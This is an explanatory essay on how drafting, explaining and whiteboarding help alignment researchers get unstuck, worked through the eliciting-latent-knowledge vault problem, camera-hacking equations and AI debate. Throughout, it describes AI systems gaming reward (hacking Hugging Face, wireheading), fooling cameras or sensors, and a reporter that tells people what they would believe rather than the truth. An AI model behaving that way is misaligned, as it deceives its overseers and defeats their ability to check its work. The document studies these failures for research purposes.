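# Writing and explaining as ways to get unstuck on AI alignment problems

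## What it means to be stuck on an alignment problem

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Much of the work is engineering and experiment, but some of it concerns problems that nobody yet knows how to state properly, and a researcher can spend weeks on one of these without finding a next step. Common advice is to put the problem into words by drafting a short post, explaining it to somebody, or working through it at a whiteboard. How much this helps depends heavily on why the researcher is stuck.

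### Alignment and its conceptual problems

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on theory, starts from the observation that machine-learning systems can behave as though they pursue goals that people struggle to understand or control. Its stated aim, "intent alignment", is to train such systems to be helpful and honest, which nobody has managed to do reliably. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that "Modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent". One of his examples is a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to get reward. Developers can penalise this, but he worries that the penalty may only produce a model that tries harder to avoid penalties.

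Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some areas, people judge success by a single number. In the ordinary sciences, people argue about what a result means, but they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and they never get to see the answer afterwards. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism. He also includes part of alignment research, such as criticizing approaches that nobody can test yet or trying to say what agency is. He thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging such work, and cites how long the disagreements last.

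By this definition a problem can stop being conceptual. Carlsmith notes that several older theoretical questions about deceptive AI became testable once models improved.

Researchers often also don't know what a solution would look like. A mathematician stuck on a proof at least knows what a proof is. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) uses the field's term "deconfusion" for clarifying such a problem, and warns against mistaking it for formalisation. A mathematical model tends to look more serious than the fuzzy intuition behind it, but it can still miss what the intuition was about.

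### The diamond in the vault

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) has both difficulties, and the researchers who posed it published their dead ends along with it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery, with an AI system controlling the machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and computes what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good rating. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they have to judge by the video. But a sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera, produces the same reassuring video as one that stops a thief.

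The predictor's computation should represent any tampering with the camera, because the predictor could hardly forecast the tampered camera's output otherwise. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. ELK is the problem of training the reporter so that its answers match the system's latent knowledge, even where people cannot check them.

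The obvious approach is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are confident of the right answer, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. Two very different reporters would pass this training with full marks:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and converts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

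On easy cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. When the tampering is good enough to fool a person, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. Mistakes in the training labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and scores higher.

Christiano and colleagues do say what they want from a solution. Start with an existing model, its architecture and its loss function (the quantity that training minimises). A solution is a modified architecture and training procedure, needing only a similar amount of computation to train, whose resulting model meets three conditions:

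1. It runs in about the same time as the original.
2. It achieves about the same loss when nobody asks it a question.
3. Given a question Q, it does not produce an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer A′.

An engineer could measure the first two. The third depends on what it means for a network to know something, and the three researchers admit that they have no formal definition. They work instead from a list of signs, including that the question concerns a plain fact about the outside world, that the AI can predict how people talk about that fact, and that some feature of its computation tracks the fact and lowers its loss by doing so. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem is solvable in the worst case, meaning by a method that works however training shapes the network.

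Experiments can address part of this. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier studies in which researchers used a model's internal activations to predict whether a statement was true, even when the model's text was misleading. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained secret knowledge into their models. For example, they trained one model to write replies that fit a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender, then tested which techniques helped a second AI model guess the secret. In the most effective techniques, the experimenter wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue.

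Those experimenters could check the guesses because they had chosen the secrets. ELK in its full form is about facts that nobody can check. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor describes a difficulty typical of conceptual problems. The idea made sense to them philosophically, but they had trouble turning it into concrete experiments on current models.

### Five ways of being stuck

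A researcher is stuck when they have an open problem, time to work on it, and no next step that seems likely to help. Being stuck probably feels much the same whatever the cause, but writing and explaining help with only some causes.

The simplest way to be stuck is to lack a fact. In ELK, one missing fact is which of the two reporters would result from gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks. Christiano and colleagues say the answer is not obvious. Writing can't settle it for any particular network, but an experimenter can learn what to look for from a clear account of how the two reporters differ.

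A researcher may instead lack a technique. In Christiano's 2026 example, he can generate mathematics problems at random and measure how many GPT-5.6 solves, but he cannot predict that rate by analysing how the network works. No one has a method for finding such explanations in a network that large. A good write-up can specify what the method would have to do, but someone still has to invent it. Sometimes technical work also clarifies the larger problem. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how progress on concrete technical problems gave the group more philosophical clarity, which led to more technical progress. People who are confused about the big picture may do better to solve a small piece of it.

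A person can also be stuck because the question is badly posed. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many questions in alignment theory are "subtly mis-posed", and "does the AI really know?" seems to be one. Asked in general, it leads to endless argument about what "know" means. They avoid this by considering only failures so blatant that nobody would dispute whether the AI knew. One could object that this only postpones the hard part, and they concede that defining knowledge is central to the problem. They reply that every proposal so far fails on the blatant cases, so the borderline ones can wait. Writing plausibly helps here, since anyone who tries to write down what an answer would look like, and can't, has learned something about the question.

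Writing may help most when the obstacle is a hidden assumption, one that the reasoning depends on but the reasoner has not stated or noticed. ELK contains a good example. Christiano and colleagues had been looking for ways to improve people's understanding of the vault so that people could label harder examples correctly. They then noticed that gradient descent might produce a model of the world that human science could not have reached with a comparable amount of computing. If so, people relying on science alone could not label the examples that matter. Christiano and colleagues next considered having people adopt the machine's model outright, but the best such model might not contain familiar concepts such as "diamond". A heading at that point reads "So are we just stuck now?" They answer that they are not necessarily stuck, because that conclusion assumes people can understand only models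 they could have discovered. This assumption is easy to doubt once someone has written it down, since people can also study a model after a machine has found it.

Fatigue is the fifth cause, and it isn't specific to alignment. Starting a new draft while tired makes the session longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, written for small research groups, recommends short breaks every hour to get up and walk around, and spending real money on food, not only junk food.

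Articulation, which means putting a thought into words, symbols or a diagram that someone else could follow, can plausibly help with badly posed questions and hidden assumptions. When a fact or technique is missing, it can only identify what is missing. A stuck researcher usually doesn't know which of the five problems they face, so an hour of writing may be worthwhile just to find out. If the writing shows that the question is clear and only a measurement is missing, the next step is to stop writing and take it.

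### What articulation can produce

Drafting means writing a short post or note while the problem is still open. Explaining means telling the problem to a listener, who may be a colleague who asks many questions or, in rubber-ducking, someone (originally a toy duck) who contributes nothing. Whiteboarding means working in diagrams and symbols on a surface that everyone in the room can see and change. MIRI's instructions for working alone give some idea of what these methods have in common. The researcher writes down everything they think they know and don't know, without worrying at first whether the claims are true or the questions meaningful, then tries to turn each line into something definitely true or false.

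In the best case, the confusion disappears because the researcher finds that the question was badly posed and no longer needs an answer. adamShimi describes this happening after he proposed a journal or conference for alignment research. Critics replied that the ordinary machine-learning venues were becoming steadily more welcoming, but he was unconvinced and couldn't say why. He resolved this by separating conceptual from applied alignment research, which the argument had treated as one. The critics' point held for applied work but not for conceptual work, which those venues almost never published.

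More often, putting a confusion into words probably turns it into a question that people can work on. This happened with the dead end in ELK. Christiano and colleagues saw that people could study a machine-made model directly, but by their own account this left them back at square one, because a person looking at a model that predicts superbly still can't tell which part of it means "diamond". But they now had a narrower problem, finding the correspondence between the AI's concepts and human ones, which they named ontology identification. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center post that announced their work, gives this mapping as the core difficulty. Other researchers could work on it and reduce it to toy cases specified fully enough to work through by hand, such as a vault with two cameras and a few lines of logic.

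A more precise question can still be very hard to answer. In the comments under adamShimi's post, Rob Bensinger, speaking for MIRI, recalls that the institute tried to sketch how to align an advanced AI and immediately ran into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals. MIRI meant to resolve these quickly and return to the sketch, but they were real gaps, and it could not fill them as soon as it had hoped. Bensinger says MIRI later moved part of its effort elsewhere, mainly because it had come to think there might not be time to finish.

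The remaining possibility is that the researcher only restates the confusion. A reader in the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals* posted a short summary of the vault, the predictor and the reporter to check their understanding of the scenarios and to refresh their memory later. This is a sensible way to study, but it made no progress on ELK itself. A researcher who does the same with their own open problem may mistake the tidier wording for progress. A rough check is to compare the possible next steps before and after writing, since an unchanged list means the problem hasn't changed either.

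### What kinds of evidence exist

Most testimony about writing and explaining in alignment research comes from researchers describing their own habits. They know the work and describe real problems, but writing presumably suits the people who publish advice about it, and few of them report the sessions that led to nothing. MIRI calls its own advice on research conversations "half-baked, ad-hoc models".

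Observers have also watched scientists in other fields at work in laboratories and meetings. They see real research, but they usually can't tell how the same group would have done if its members had kept quiet. Experiments on explanation can make that comparison because the experimenter decides who explains. However, the subjects are mostly students, and the experimenter already knows the answers to the problems, whereas a conceptual problem has no known answer. A controlled study of alignment researchers working on their own open problems would be better evidence than any of these, but one may not exist.

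## How writing a problem out exposes a hidden assumption

OpenAI once tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball. Instead, the arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it looked as though it was grasping the ball. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, ARC researcher Eric Neyman mentions an obvious fix, adding a second camera at another angle so that the arm can't get in front of both. Someone thinking about the vault in ELK might also suggest a second camera, reasoning that two are much harder to fool than one. That reasoning depends on a hidden assumption about how the cameras get fooled. A person can hold the idea for weeks without noticing the assumption, but will probably find it within an hour of trying to write the idea out properly.

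### What a writer has to decide

In private thought, "two cameras" can lead straight to "safe". On paper the steps need an order, and a first attempt might look like this:

1. A thief can hack one camera.
2. Hacking two cameras is harder than hacking one.
3. So if both cameras show a diamond, the diamond is almost certainly there.

The third line doesn't follow from the second. "Harder" could mean a hundred times harder or barely harder, depending on whether a thief who has hacked one camera can hack the other with no extra effort. With the lines next to each other, the writer can see that a premise is missing. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski (2022) wants any argument that a plan for AI is safe to be laid out this way, with assumptions that are explicit, as few as possible and as plausible as possible, because each one is another way for the plan to fail. Listing the assumptions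 also lets the writer count how many could be false before the whole case fails. Demski's example has three assumptions and three separate arguments, each using a different pair, so if any one assumption is false, one argument still holds.

The writer also has to keep each word to one meaning. If "hack" means taking over a camera's feed, the thief has two feeds to take over. But a thief who leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal fools both cameras without touching either. If "hack" covers that case too, line 2 is no longer reliable. In alignment, the word that shifts in meaning is often "knowledge". In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano considers an AI system whose predictor can't tell tampered sensors from intact ones. He advises against ruling this out as an alignment failure on the grounds that the system doesn't "know" it is deceiving anyone. While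 "knowledge" remains so vague, people can use the same argument to dismiss every failure they don't understand.

The sentence "The cameras might get hacked" leaves out the hacker. A burglar with a ladder has to visit each camera in turn, but an AI system that runs the vault's machinery may be able to reach both through the same wiring. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Mark Xu, one of the three researchers who posed ELK, imagined a grimmer case. An AI system kills everyone and hacks all the heartbeat sensors and cameras together, so that every reading still shows healthy people. Line 2 looks much weaker once the writer has specified that kind of hacker.

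Claims also need a scope, such as "all", "some" or "usually". Demski says he could easily forgive a newcomer for concluding from the alignment literature that AI systems trained by reward will "wirehead", meaning seize control of the reward signal. He thinks the researchers mean only that rewards can't rule this out. The difference between "will" and "could" matters to anyone designing a system. Demski thinks a plan that counts on wireheading would be about as doomed as one that counts on its absence.

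Finally, writing leaves a record to reread and check. adamShimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021) describes an argument that seems to clarify everything until a colleague points out a weak step or people turn out to disagree about the terms. The researcher then can't even say clearly why it failed. Someone who has the three lines on paper can cross out the third and write down why.

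Writing in English doesn't force a writer to do any of this. "The sensors could be compromised" is grammatical without saying who would compromise them, and plenty of published writing uses "knowledge" in several senses on one page. The benefit comes from writing for somebody who could follow the argument and object to it, or from choosing a notation that makes vagueness difficult, as Xu did with the cameras.

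### Two cameras and a diamond

In Xu's toy case, d means that the diamond is in the vault, hx means that someone has hacked camera x, and hy means that someone has hacked camera y. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if its own hack is in place:

> x = d OR hx
>
> y = d OR hy

"OR" here includes the case where both are true. The direct translator, which is the honest reporter from ELK, should answer d. The idea of trusting the cameras when they agree becomes the rule x AND y, and substituting the two equations shows what that rule really reports:

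> x AND y = (d OR hx) AND (d OR hy) = d OR (hx AND hy)

If the diamond is there, both brackets are true and the rule is right. If it isn't, the first bracket reduces to hx and the second to hy, so the rule wrongly reports a diamond exactly when both hacks are in place.

The numbers in this example are invented and don't come from Xu. Suppose that each hack is in place on 10% of the nights when the diamond is gone. The hacks might be independent, so that the presence of one doesn't change the probability of the other, or perfectly correlated, so that they always occur together.

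| Hack on x? | Hack on y? | What x AND y reports (no diamond) | Chance, independent hacks | Chance, perfectly correlated hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No diamond (right) | 81% | 90% |
| Yes | No | No diamond (right) | 9% | 0% |
| No | Yes | No diamond (right) | 9% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | Diamond (wrong) | 1% | 10% |

If the hacks are independent, the second camera cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, and a third would cut it to 0.1%. If they are perfectly correlated, adding cameras leaves the rate at 10%. For two cameras whose hacks have correlation ρ, the error rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of one half gives 5.5%. So the three-line argument left out the premise that the hacks are close to independent. That premise is reasonable for dust on a lens, but much less so for a single capable system acting to make both cameras show the same thing.

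The phrase "10% of the time" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to all nights or only to nights when the diamond is missing. Suppose the diamond is missing on a hundred of a thousand nights, and a thief hacks both cameras on exactly those hundred. Each camera is hacked on 10% of all nights, but the rule x AND y reports that the diamond is there whenever it is missing, so the error rate without a diamond is 100%. Xu raises a more general form of this problem when he asks what to do if d, hx and hy are all outputs of some complicated circuit, so that the hacks aren't even independent of the diamond.

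He also asks about a stricter rule, d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy, which reports a diamond only if the diamond is there and nobody has touched either camera. It never reports a diamond that isn't there, but it misses a real one whenever either camera is hacked. If hacks are equally common on nights when the diamond is safe, this happens on 19% of those nights with independent hacks and 10% with perfectly correlated ones, so correlation now reduces these errors. Xu leaves open whether the rule is acceptable. It seems to be a right answer to "is everything in the vault as it should be?" but not to "is the diamond there?", and people could easily treat these as the same question in ordinary conversation about the vault.

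If something can also block a camera's view, which Xu writes as ox and oy, the first equation becomes x = (d AND NOT ox) OR hx, and the second changes in the same way. Now x AND y can be false even when the diamond is safely on its pedestal, for example because a coat is hanging over a camera that hasn't been tampered with.

### When one hack reaches both cameras

Xu then takes the correlation to its limit and replaces both hacks with a single one, h:

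> x = d OR h
>
> y = d OR h

Swapping d and h changes neither equation, since "d OR h" and "h OR d" are the same condition. Nothing in the model separates a diamond from a hack. This is easy to miss because a reader sees d and thinks of a diamond, but the quantities inside a trained predictor would have no labels. Suppose someone found two such quantities and worked out that each camera shows a diamond whenever at least one of them is true. The equations alone would give no more reason to pick the first quantity as the diamond than the second. Even a reporter with direct access to both quantities couldn't tell which of them was the diamond, so the problem goes beyond unreliable cameras.

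Xu asks what structure the simplified model is missing, though one could also take this as a proof that ELK is impossible. Diamonds and hacks are different in a real vault, so his equations must leave out whatever makes them different. The equations specify which conditions put a diamond on the screen, but not how each condition does so.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes joint work by Christiano and Xu, tries to detect when a diamond looks steady on camera for an abnormal reason. Normally it looks steady because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but now it looks steady because the robber studied the diamond and made the fake to match. ARC's plan is to find the normal reason using training cases in which nobody tampered with anything,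 then test whether that reason still applies to each new prediction of a steady picture.

This would break the symmetry in Xu's equations. In clean training cases h is always false, so only d can be responsible for what the cameras show. If both cameras later show a diamond while d is false, something else must be producing the images. The second step looks easy in the toy case because there are two separate quantities that anyone can read off. A large network may not contain such clearly separated quantities, and ARC says in the same post that it doesn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation".

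ARC also gives toy cases that include more of the missing structure. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Small patterns called gliders move diagonally across the grid, and sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75) detect live cells. In every training example where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled from one to the other. The task is to distinguish this from a case where two different gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The sensor readings match in both cases, but the model now contains the histories that led to them, which a method could use to tell the cases apart.

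Whether a method can always find it is a separate question. Christiano's closest approach to a counterexample comes from prime numbers. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a, dividing aⁿ by n and seeing whether the remainder is a. Primes always pass, and almost everything that passes is prime. But a few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17 and passes because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. Someone who defined "prime" as "passes the test" and then searched for a prime with a rare extra property might get a Carmichael number instead. In the same way, an AI system that searches for actions whose predicted videos look good might find tampering.

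Mathematicians have better tests that separate the two, so primes aren't a true counterexample. Christiano had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that nobody knows how to tell apart efficiently. Still, he gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He thought such a broad claim was unlikely to hold for every possible computation.

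The stuck question has sharpened from "How would we know that the diamond is really there?" to "Can we inspect a predictor and tell which of two causes produced its prediction?" It's hard to say how much Xu's four-symbol model contributed to this, but it isolates the same gap. The sharper question is still unsolved. Mike Winer, in his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center, writes that the hope sounds sensible in English but that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He says it is mostly on hold while ARC works on why models do well in the first place. Christiano's plan in *Returning to ARC* still depends on finding mechanistic explanations of what networks do.

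### Stating a rule and trying to break it

The camera case is part of a routine that Xu recommends for theoretical work and developed largely in conversation with Christiano. The researcher works out what they want to happen in a particular case, states a general rule that would produce it, and looks for another case in which the rule produces a result they don't want. After each failure, they revise either the rule or their idea of what they wanted, then repeat the process. Xu often spends a day or two on one step, but he would start to worry after about three, because the feedback comes from moving between steps.

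A made-up rule for the camera example shows how this happens. Suppose there are two separate hacks, each affecting one camera, and the researcher wants the reporter to answer d. To pick out d without relying on its name, they might say "choose the quantity that affects every camera". This works because the diamond affects both cameras. But if a single shared hack also affects both, the rule can't choose between the hack and the diamond. The rule assumed that only the diamond affects both cameras, which was true in the first case but had not been written down. Xu tells researchers to ask whether all the cases they are considering share some property that the rule depends on, and whether that property really holds everywhere.

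A precise requirement is easier to violate than a vague one. Xu gives the example of a procedure for sorting lists that has to finish in fewer than 2n log₂ n comparisons, where n is the length of the list. For a list of four numbers, that means fewer than 16, so anyone can run the procedure on 4, 2, 1, 3 and count the comparisons. If the procedure only has to be "fast enough", no list can show that it fails. Xu is equally suspicious of the feeling that an idea is just broken, and wants researchers to keep going until they can state exactly why it fails.

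Much of his advice is a set of questions for making a case more specific:

- Can I write this as pseudocode, or as a circuit with literally every detail filled in?
- If I think some outcome is bad, can I tell a story in which it leads to actual harm?
- Can I model the same real situation in two ways, and do I want the same thing in both? For example, "a AND b" and "NOT (NOT a OR NOT b)" are the same condition, so a rule that treats them differently has something wrong with it.
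- Can I think of two different real situations that this one model would describe, and do I want different things in them?

Asking the last question would immediately expose the problem with the symmetric camera model. The same two equations describe a vault where the first quantity is the diamond and one where it is the hack, but the right answer is different for each.

An example can be specific without being realistic. Xu thinks "you have pictures of animals, some of which are dogs" is a poor example, because real pictures contain a lot of structure that nobody has described. He prefers strings of 1,000 random bits from a stated distribution, where a string counts as a "dog" if its first 50 bits are all 1. A researcher can check every claim about these strings.

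Working this way is fast. ARC rejects any algorithm for which it can see a plausible story of eventual failure, and says this lets it rule out most algorithms on paper without implementing them. Most of the proposals in the original ELK report were rejected this way. Xu describes them as quick attempts at the full problem, each with some real chance of working, and says their failures gave the group a much better sense of where the difficulty lay. ARC also says the approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic machine-learning systems.

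Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, presses this point in a comment on Demski's post, which describes the same routine as a game between a Builder who proposes solutions and a Breaker who finds counterexamples. Turner worries that each counterexample pushes researchers further toward a small set of contorted solutions. His example is a system rewarded for approaching diamonds. A Breaker might object that the system could learn to care about the reward process instead of diamonds, and the Builder would then give up on simple reward training and design something elaborate. But which of the two the system learns depends on details of the network and its training, which researchers can study with experiments. Demski replies that the Builder is free to answer a counterexample with this kind of argument, and that the bias may come from how people play the game.

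Both seem partly right. The rules of the game don't force anyone to abandon a proposal too soon, but a neat counterexample on paper can look more conclusive than it is. Xu guards against this by going back to the real case whenever a simplified model seems to prove a task impossible, and asking whether he still believes the task is impossible. People routinely solve particular instances of problems that computer scientists consider intractable in general, because those instances have structure that the general statement leaves out. This habit led Xu to ask what structure was missing from the symmetric cameras example, which he could have read as a proof against ELK.

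### How early to be exact

Xu says that being specific and concrete is generally the most important thing in research. Turner's advice in *How I do research* (2019) sounds like the opposite. He warns that formalising your thoughts too early produces "useless mathy sludge" made out of your own confusion. Having mathematics that represents your thoughts doesn't mean you have made progress.

Turner illustrates the danger with someone who defines "information" by saying that an observation gives you information about a hypothesis when it makes you more confident in it. The information gained is then P(h | o) − P(h), the probability of the hypothesis after the observation minus the probability before. This fits memorising a date or hearing a friend's address. But suppose astronomers find that Mercury's orbit doesn't match Newton's predictions, and their confidence in his theory falls from 99%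 to 60% (the percentages are made up). The formula gives −0.39, which would mean they lost information by making an important discovery.

The formula was arguably useful even though it was wrong, because it was exact enough for one case to refute it, unlike "information is, roughly, learning things". But this only helps if the researcher looks for such a case, and adamShimi complains that people who rush to formalise often don't. They feel relieved to be doing mathematics again and start studying the definition instead of the idea. He admits to having done this himself with a definition of goal-directed behaviour. John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who pointed out that mistake, suggests a remedy in the comments. He generally expects to need at least three uses of a concept, as different from one another as possible, before he trusts an account of it.

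Xu and Turner also recommend exactness about different things. Xu makes a situation exact. His equations don't define knowledge or honesty, and he stipulates that d means the diamond is there. Turner warns against making a concept exact before you understand it, but he is happy with concrete cases and tells readers to assume "a ridiculous amount of stuff" and pare it down later. A bad toy case may waste an afternoon, though it can mislead for longer. When Turner worked on limiting the side effects of AI systems, he began by thinking about vases. They helped him start to understand the problem, but he later decided they were a red herring.

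Xu's advice fits a researcher who can tell what they want in a particular case but can't yet say why. They should fill in every detail, because a general rule will have to deal with them all. Turner's advice fits a researcher who keeps changing their mind about what the concept should cover, because a formula written at that stage would only record their current confusion and make it look finished.

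MIRI's routine of starting with loose claims and tightening them leads from one state to the other, and is probably the best default for someone who doesn't know which state they are in. The field guide recommends looking along the way for the simplest case that is still confusing. A researcher might start with "Two cameras are much harder to fool than one" and tighten it to "If each hack has a 10% chance and they are independent, both occur 1% of the time," which anyone can check. The guide advises writing up any concrete mathematical result or question that comes out of this, since a good write-up often adds to the writer's understanding.

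Demski divides the game into an informal early stage and a formal late one, and uses the objections to a plan to judge when to move from one to the other. A critic who thinks the whole plan is hopeless should be able to show it with an informal counterexample, and formalizing the plan wouldn't save it. If only minor technical objections remain, the plan is plausible enough to be worth making precise. He thinks this brings together two styles of alignment research that people tend to contrast. Christiano's style works through concrete proposals and their failures, while MIRI's tries to clarify the basic concepts first. Demski thinks working through proposals shows which concepts keep causing problems.

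Some confusions can be resolved without a formula. When formal work does help, adamShimi says, it rarely takes more than graphs, probability distributions and a little geometry and analysis. He wrote his warning about formalism for people with a background in mathematics or theoretical computer science, who are drawn to equations. He gives the opposite advice to people from philosophy and the social sciences, because they already distrust formal models and would probably learn more by building a few simple ones.

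## Drafting a short post before there is a result

A researcher with no theorem, experiment or solution to report can still write about what confuses them, what they would guess, and why. They might finish the draft in an afternoon. Starting is usually the hard part, and several methods can help.

### Where to begin

MIRI wrote its solo procedure partly for people who doubt that anyone can do real research in an afternoon. The researcher first lists the things they don't know how to do or feel confused about. If nothing comes to mind, they tell themselves that they must know how to solve the whole problem, then describe the solution in detail until they get stuck. They pick the question that interests them most and keep the rest of the list in view in case they run out of ideas on the first one.

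Researchers then write down what they think they know and don't know about the question, without checking it first, and afterwards revise each line until it is definitely true or false. This usually raises smaller questions, which they treat the same way, following their curiosity instead of trying to be complete. Even if they are sure their first five ideas will be wrong, MIRI wants them to write the ideas down and try to make them work, because that is how they'll find out what goes wrong.

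John Wentworth's *How To Write Quickly While Maintaining Epistemic Rigor* (2021) addresses a later obstacle, when someone writes out an interesting idea, realises they aren't sure it's true, goes looking for evidence, and gives up weeks later without publishing anything. Wentworth advises writers to stop looking for support and describe, as accurately as possible, why they currently believe the idea. This needs no new research, so a researcher can do it before having any results.

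Wentworth illustrates this with a theory about empires. He looked up the peak populations of premodern empires and found that the big ones mostly reached about 60 to 80 million people. The United States passed 60 million at its 1890 census, which officials had to automate because counting by hand might have taken until the next census. Perhaps premodern empires stopped growing because they couldn't process enough information. Wentworth puts little confidence in this theory because he thought of it after seeing the numbers. They would have been impressive evidence if he had predicted the match beforehand. Readers can't tell how seriously to take the theory without knowing whether it came before the numbers, and a list of citations wouldn't include that.

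Wentworth wrote many of his posts on abstraction this way. He was trying to publish an update roughly every week, and most weeks he had no new theorem, so he explained what he was thinking about and why it seemed important. He thinks some of his best posts came from asking why he believed an idea, finding tangled intuitions he couldn't yet explain, and working through them. But he is a prolific writer recommending his own habit, and one reader who reviewed the post favorably couldn't remember it making them write faster. That reader thought it had probably made them more rigorous instead.

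Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains in *Learning By Writing* how he researches a topic. He reads the one to three most prominent pieces on it, then writes down and defends a hypothesis long before he is qualified to have one. He lists its weaknesses, reads about whichever one seems most likely to change his mind, and restates the hypothesis whenever it changes. Once he can no longer easily find problems himself, he asks friends for criticism, and later experts and the public.

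He began one investigation with the claim that human life has steadily improved throughout history. By writing it down, he saw that he already had plenty of charts for the last few hundred years and that the claim was weakest on hunter-gatherers. He then argued the opposite, that hunter-gatherers had got some important things right and agriculture had ruined them. He now thinks both versions are wrong, but each helped him decide what to read next.

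Karnofsky designed this method for topics where other people have already gathered evidence, such as violence among early humans. On an open problem, such as what it means for a neural network to know something, a researcher can't look up the answer. They can still write an early hypothesis, list its weaknesses and argue the other side, but they need another way to find out if they're wrong, such as a toy case, a small experiment or a colleague. Otherwise they could keep switching sides and find every draft persuasive.

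It may also help to guess at the obstacle instead of the solution. For example, someone can test the hypothesis that ELK is hard because we can't tell which part of the model means "diamond" against cases long before they have a solution. Even on ordinary topics, Karnofsky finds the process tiring. He often feels that he knows exactly what he thinks, then starts writing and discovers that he doesn't, and he can rarely predict when he'll finish.

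### An invented draft about AI debate

This example is constructed. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that people can judge such a debate correctly even when they couldn't have answered the question themselves. Suppose a researcher finds this plausible but has no proof or experiment. They write:

> Debate between two AIs favors the truth because lies are harder to defend.

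Following Wentworth's rule, they add where the belief came from:

> I'm mostly thinking of cross-examination. A witness who lies about where they were has to invent more lies to support the first, and eventually one of them contradicts a phone record.

A colleague reads this and asks, "Harder for which judge, checking what?" The first sentence didn't mention a judge. In the courtroom, the lie fails because somebody can look up the phone record, so the researcher tries to find out how much depends on being able to look it up.

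They begin with a case where debate clearly works. A ledger has 1,048,576 entries, far too many for the judge to add up, and one debater claims a false total. The honest debater asks the liar for the totals of the first and second halves. If these don't add up to the claimed total, the judge can see that immediately. If they do, at least one of them must be false, so the honest debater picks a false one and asks the liar to split it the same way. After 20 splits only one entry is left, and the judge looks it up. The judge needs at most 20 additions and one lookup to catch the lie.

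The vault from ELK is a harder case. One debater claims that the diamond is still there, and the other claims that a thief has swapped it for a fake. They might narrow their disagreement down to whether a certain quantity inside the predictor represents the diamond. The judge can't look that up, so the debater who sounds more plausible may win.

Debate can also fail when the judge is able to check every step. In the ledger, the honest debater knew which half was false. Now suppose the liar presents an argument with a thousand steps and one error, and the honest debater is sure that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the error. Checking one step at random would catch it only one time in a thousand. The researcher can finally write down the hidden assumption:

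> Whenever an answer is false, the honest debater can find a particular false statement behind it that the judge is able to check.

People who study debate already know about these difficulties, but the draft has given the researcher a much better question than they had an hour ago: for which kinds of argument can an honest debater find the error? Unlike the original sentence, this question suggests something to try. The researcher could write out a ten-step argument with one mistake in it and work out by hand what a debater would have to know to find it.

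### The MIRI writing days

On 10 July 2018, everyone at the MIRI Summer Fellows Program spent the day writing AI Alignment Forum posts about ideas they had been thinking about. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects the 28 posts, by 24 authors. MIRI held another writing day for a whole summer program on 22 August 2019, and Ben Pace's *Announcement* (2019) gives its aim as practising the skills needed to use the forum as a research strategy. Nobody advertised the day as a way to get unstuck, but it let participants, most of whom weren't used to blogging, try writing, publishing and getting feedback in a single day.

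Many of the 2018 posts were about decision theory, probability and what makes something an agent. Some were plainly unfinished. Dacyn posted *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, then posted again under the same title with "second attempt at explaining" added. Pace's *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* lists 32 posts besides the announcement, including *Vague Thoughts and Questions about Agent Structures* and *Formalising decision theory is hard*. Both titles suggest that their authors were willing to publish before they had an answer.

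It's harder to say what the posts led to. MIRI's newsletter highlighted several from 2019, including Evan Hubinger's *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Corrigibility* and two by Daniel Kokotajlo. One of Kokotajlo's, *The Commitment Races Problem*, has the highest score in Pace's list. But a highlight or a high score only shows that people liked a post. Wentworth's *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* is probably the best candidate for a post that led to later work, since he went on to write a long series about abstraction. Even that is uncertain, because MIRI names the post as a product of the writing day but Pace doesn't list it, and Wentworth might have pursued the subject anyway.

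A group at a writing day can produce about thirty posts, but nobody recorded who was stuck that morning, so we can't tell whether writing got anyone unstuck. They wrote about ideas they already had, and some participants may have needed only the time to write them up.

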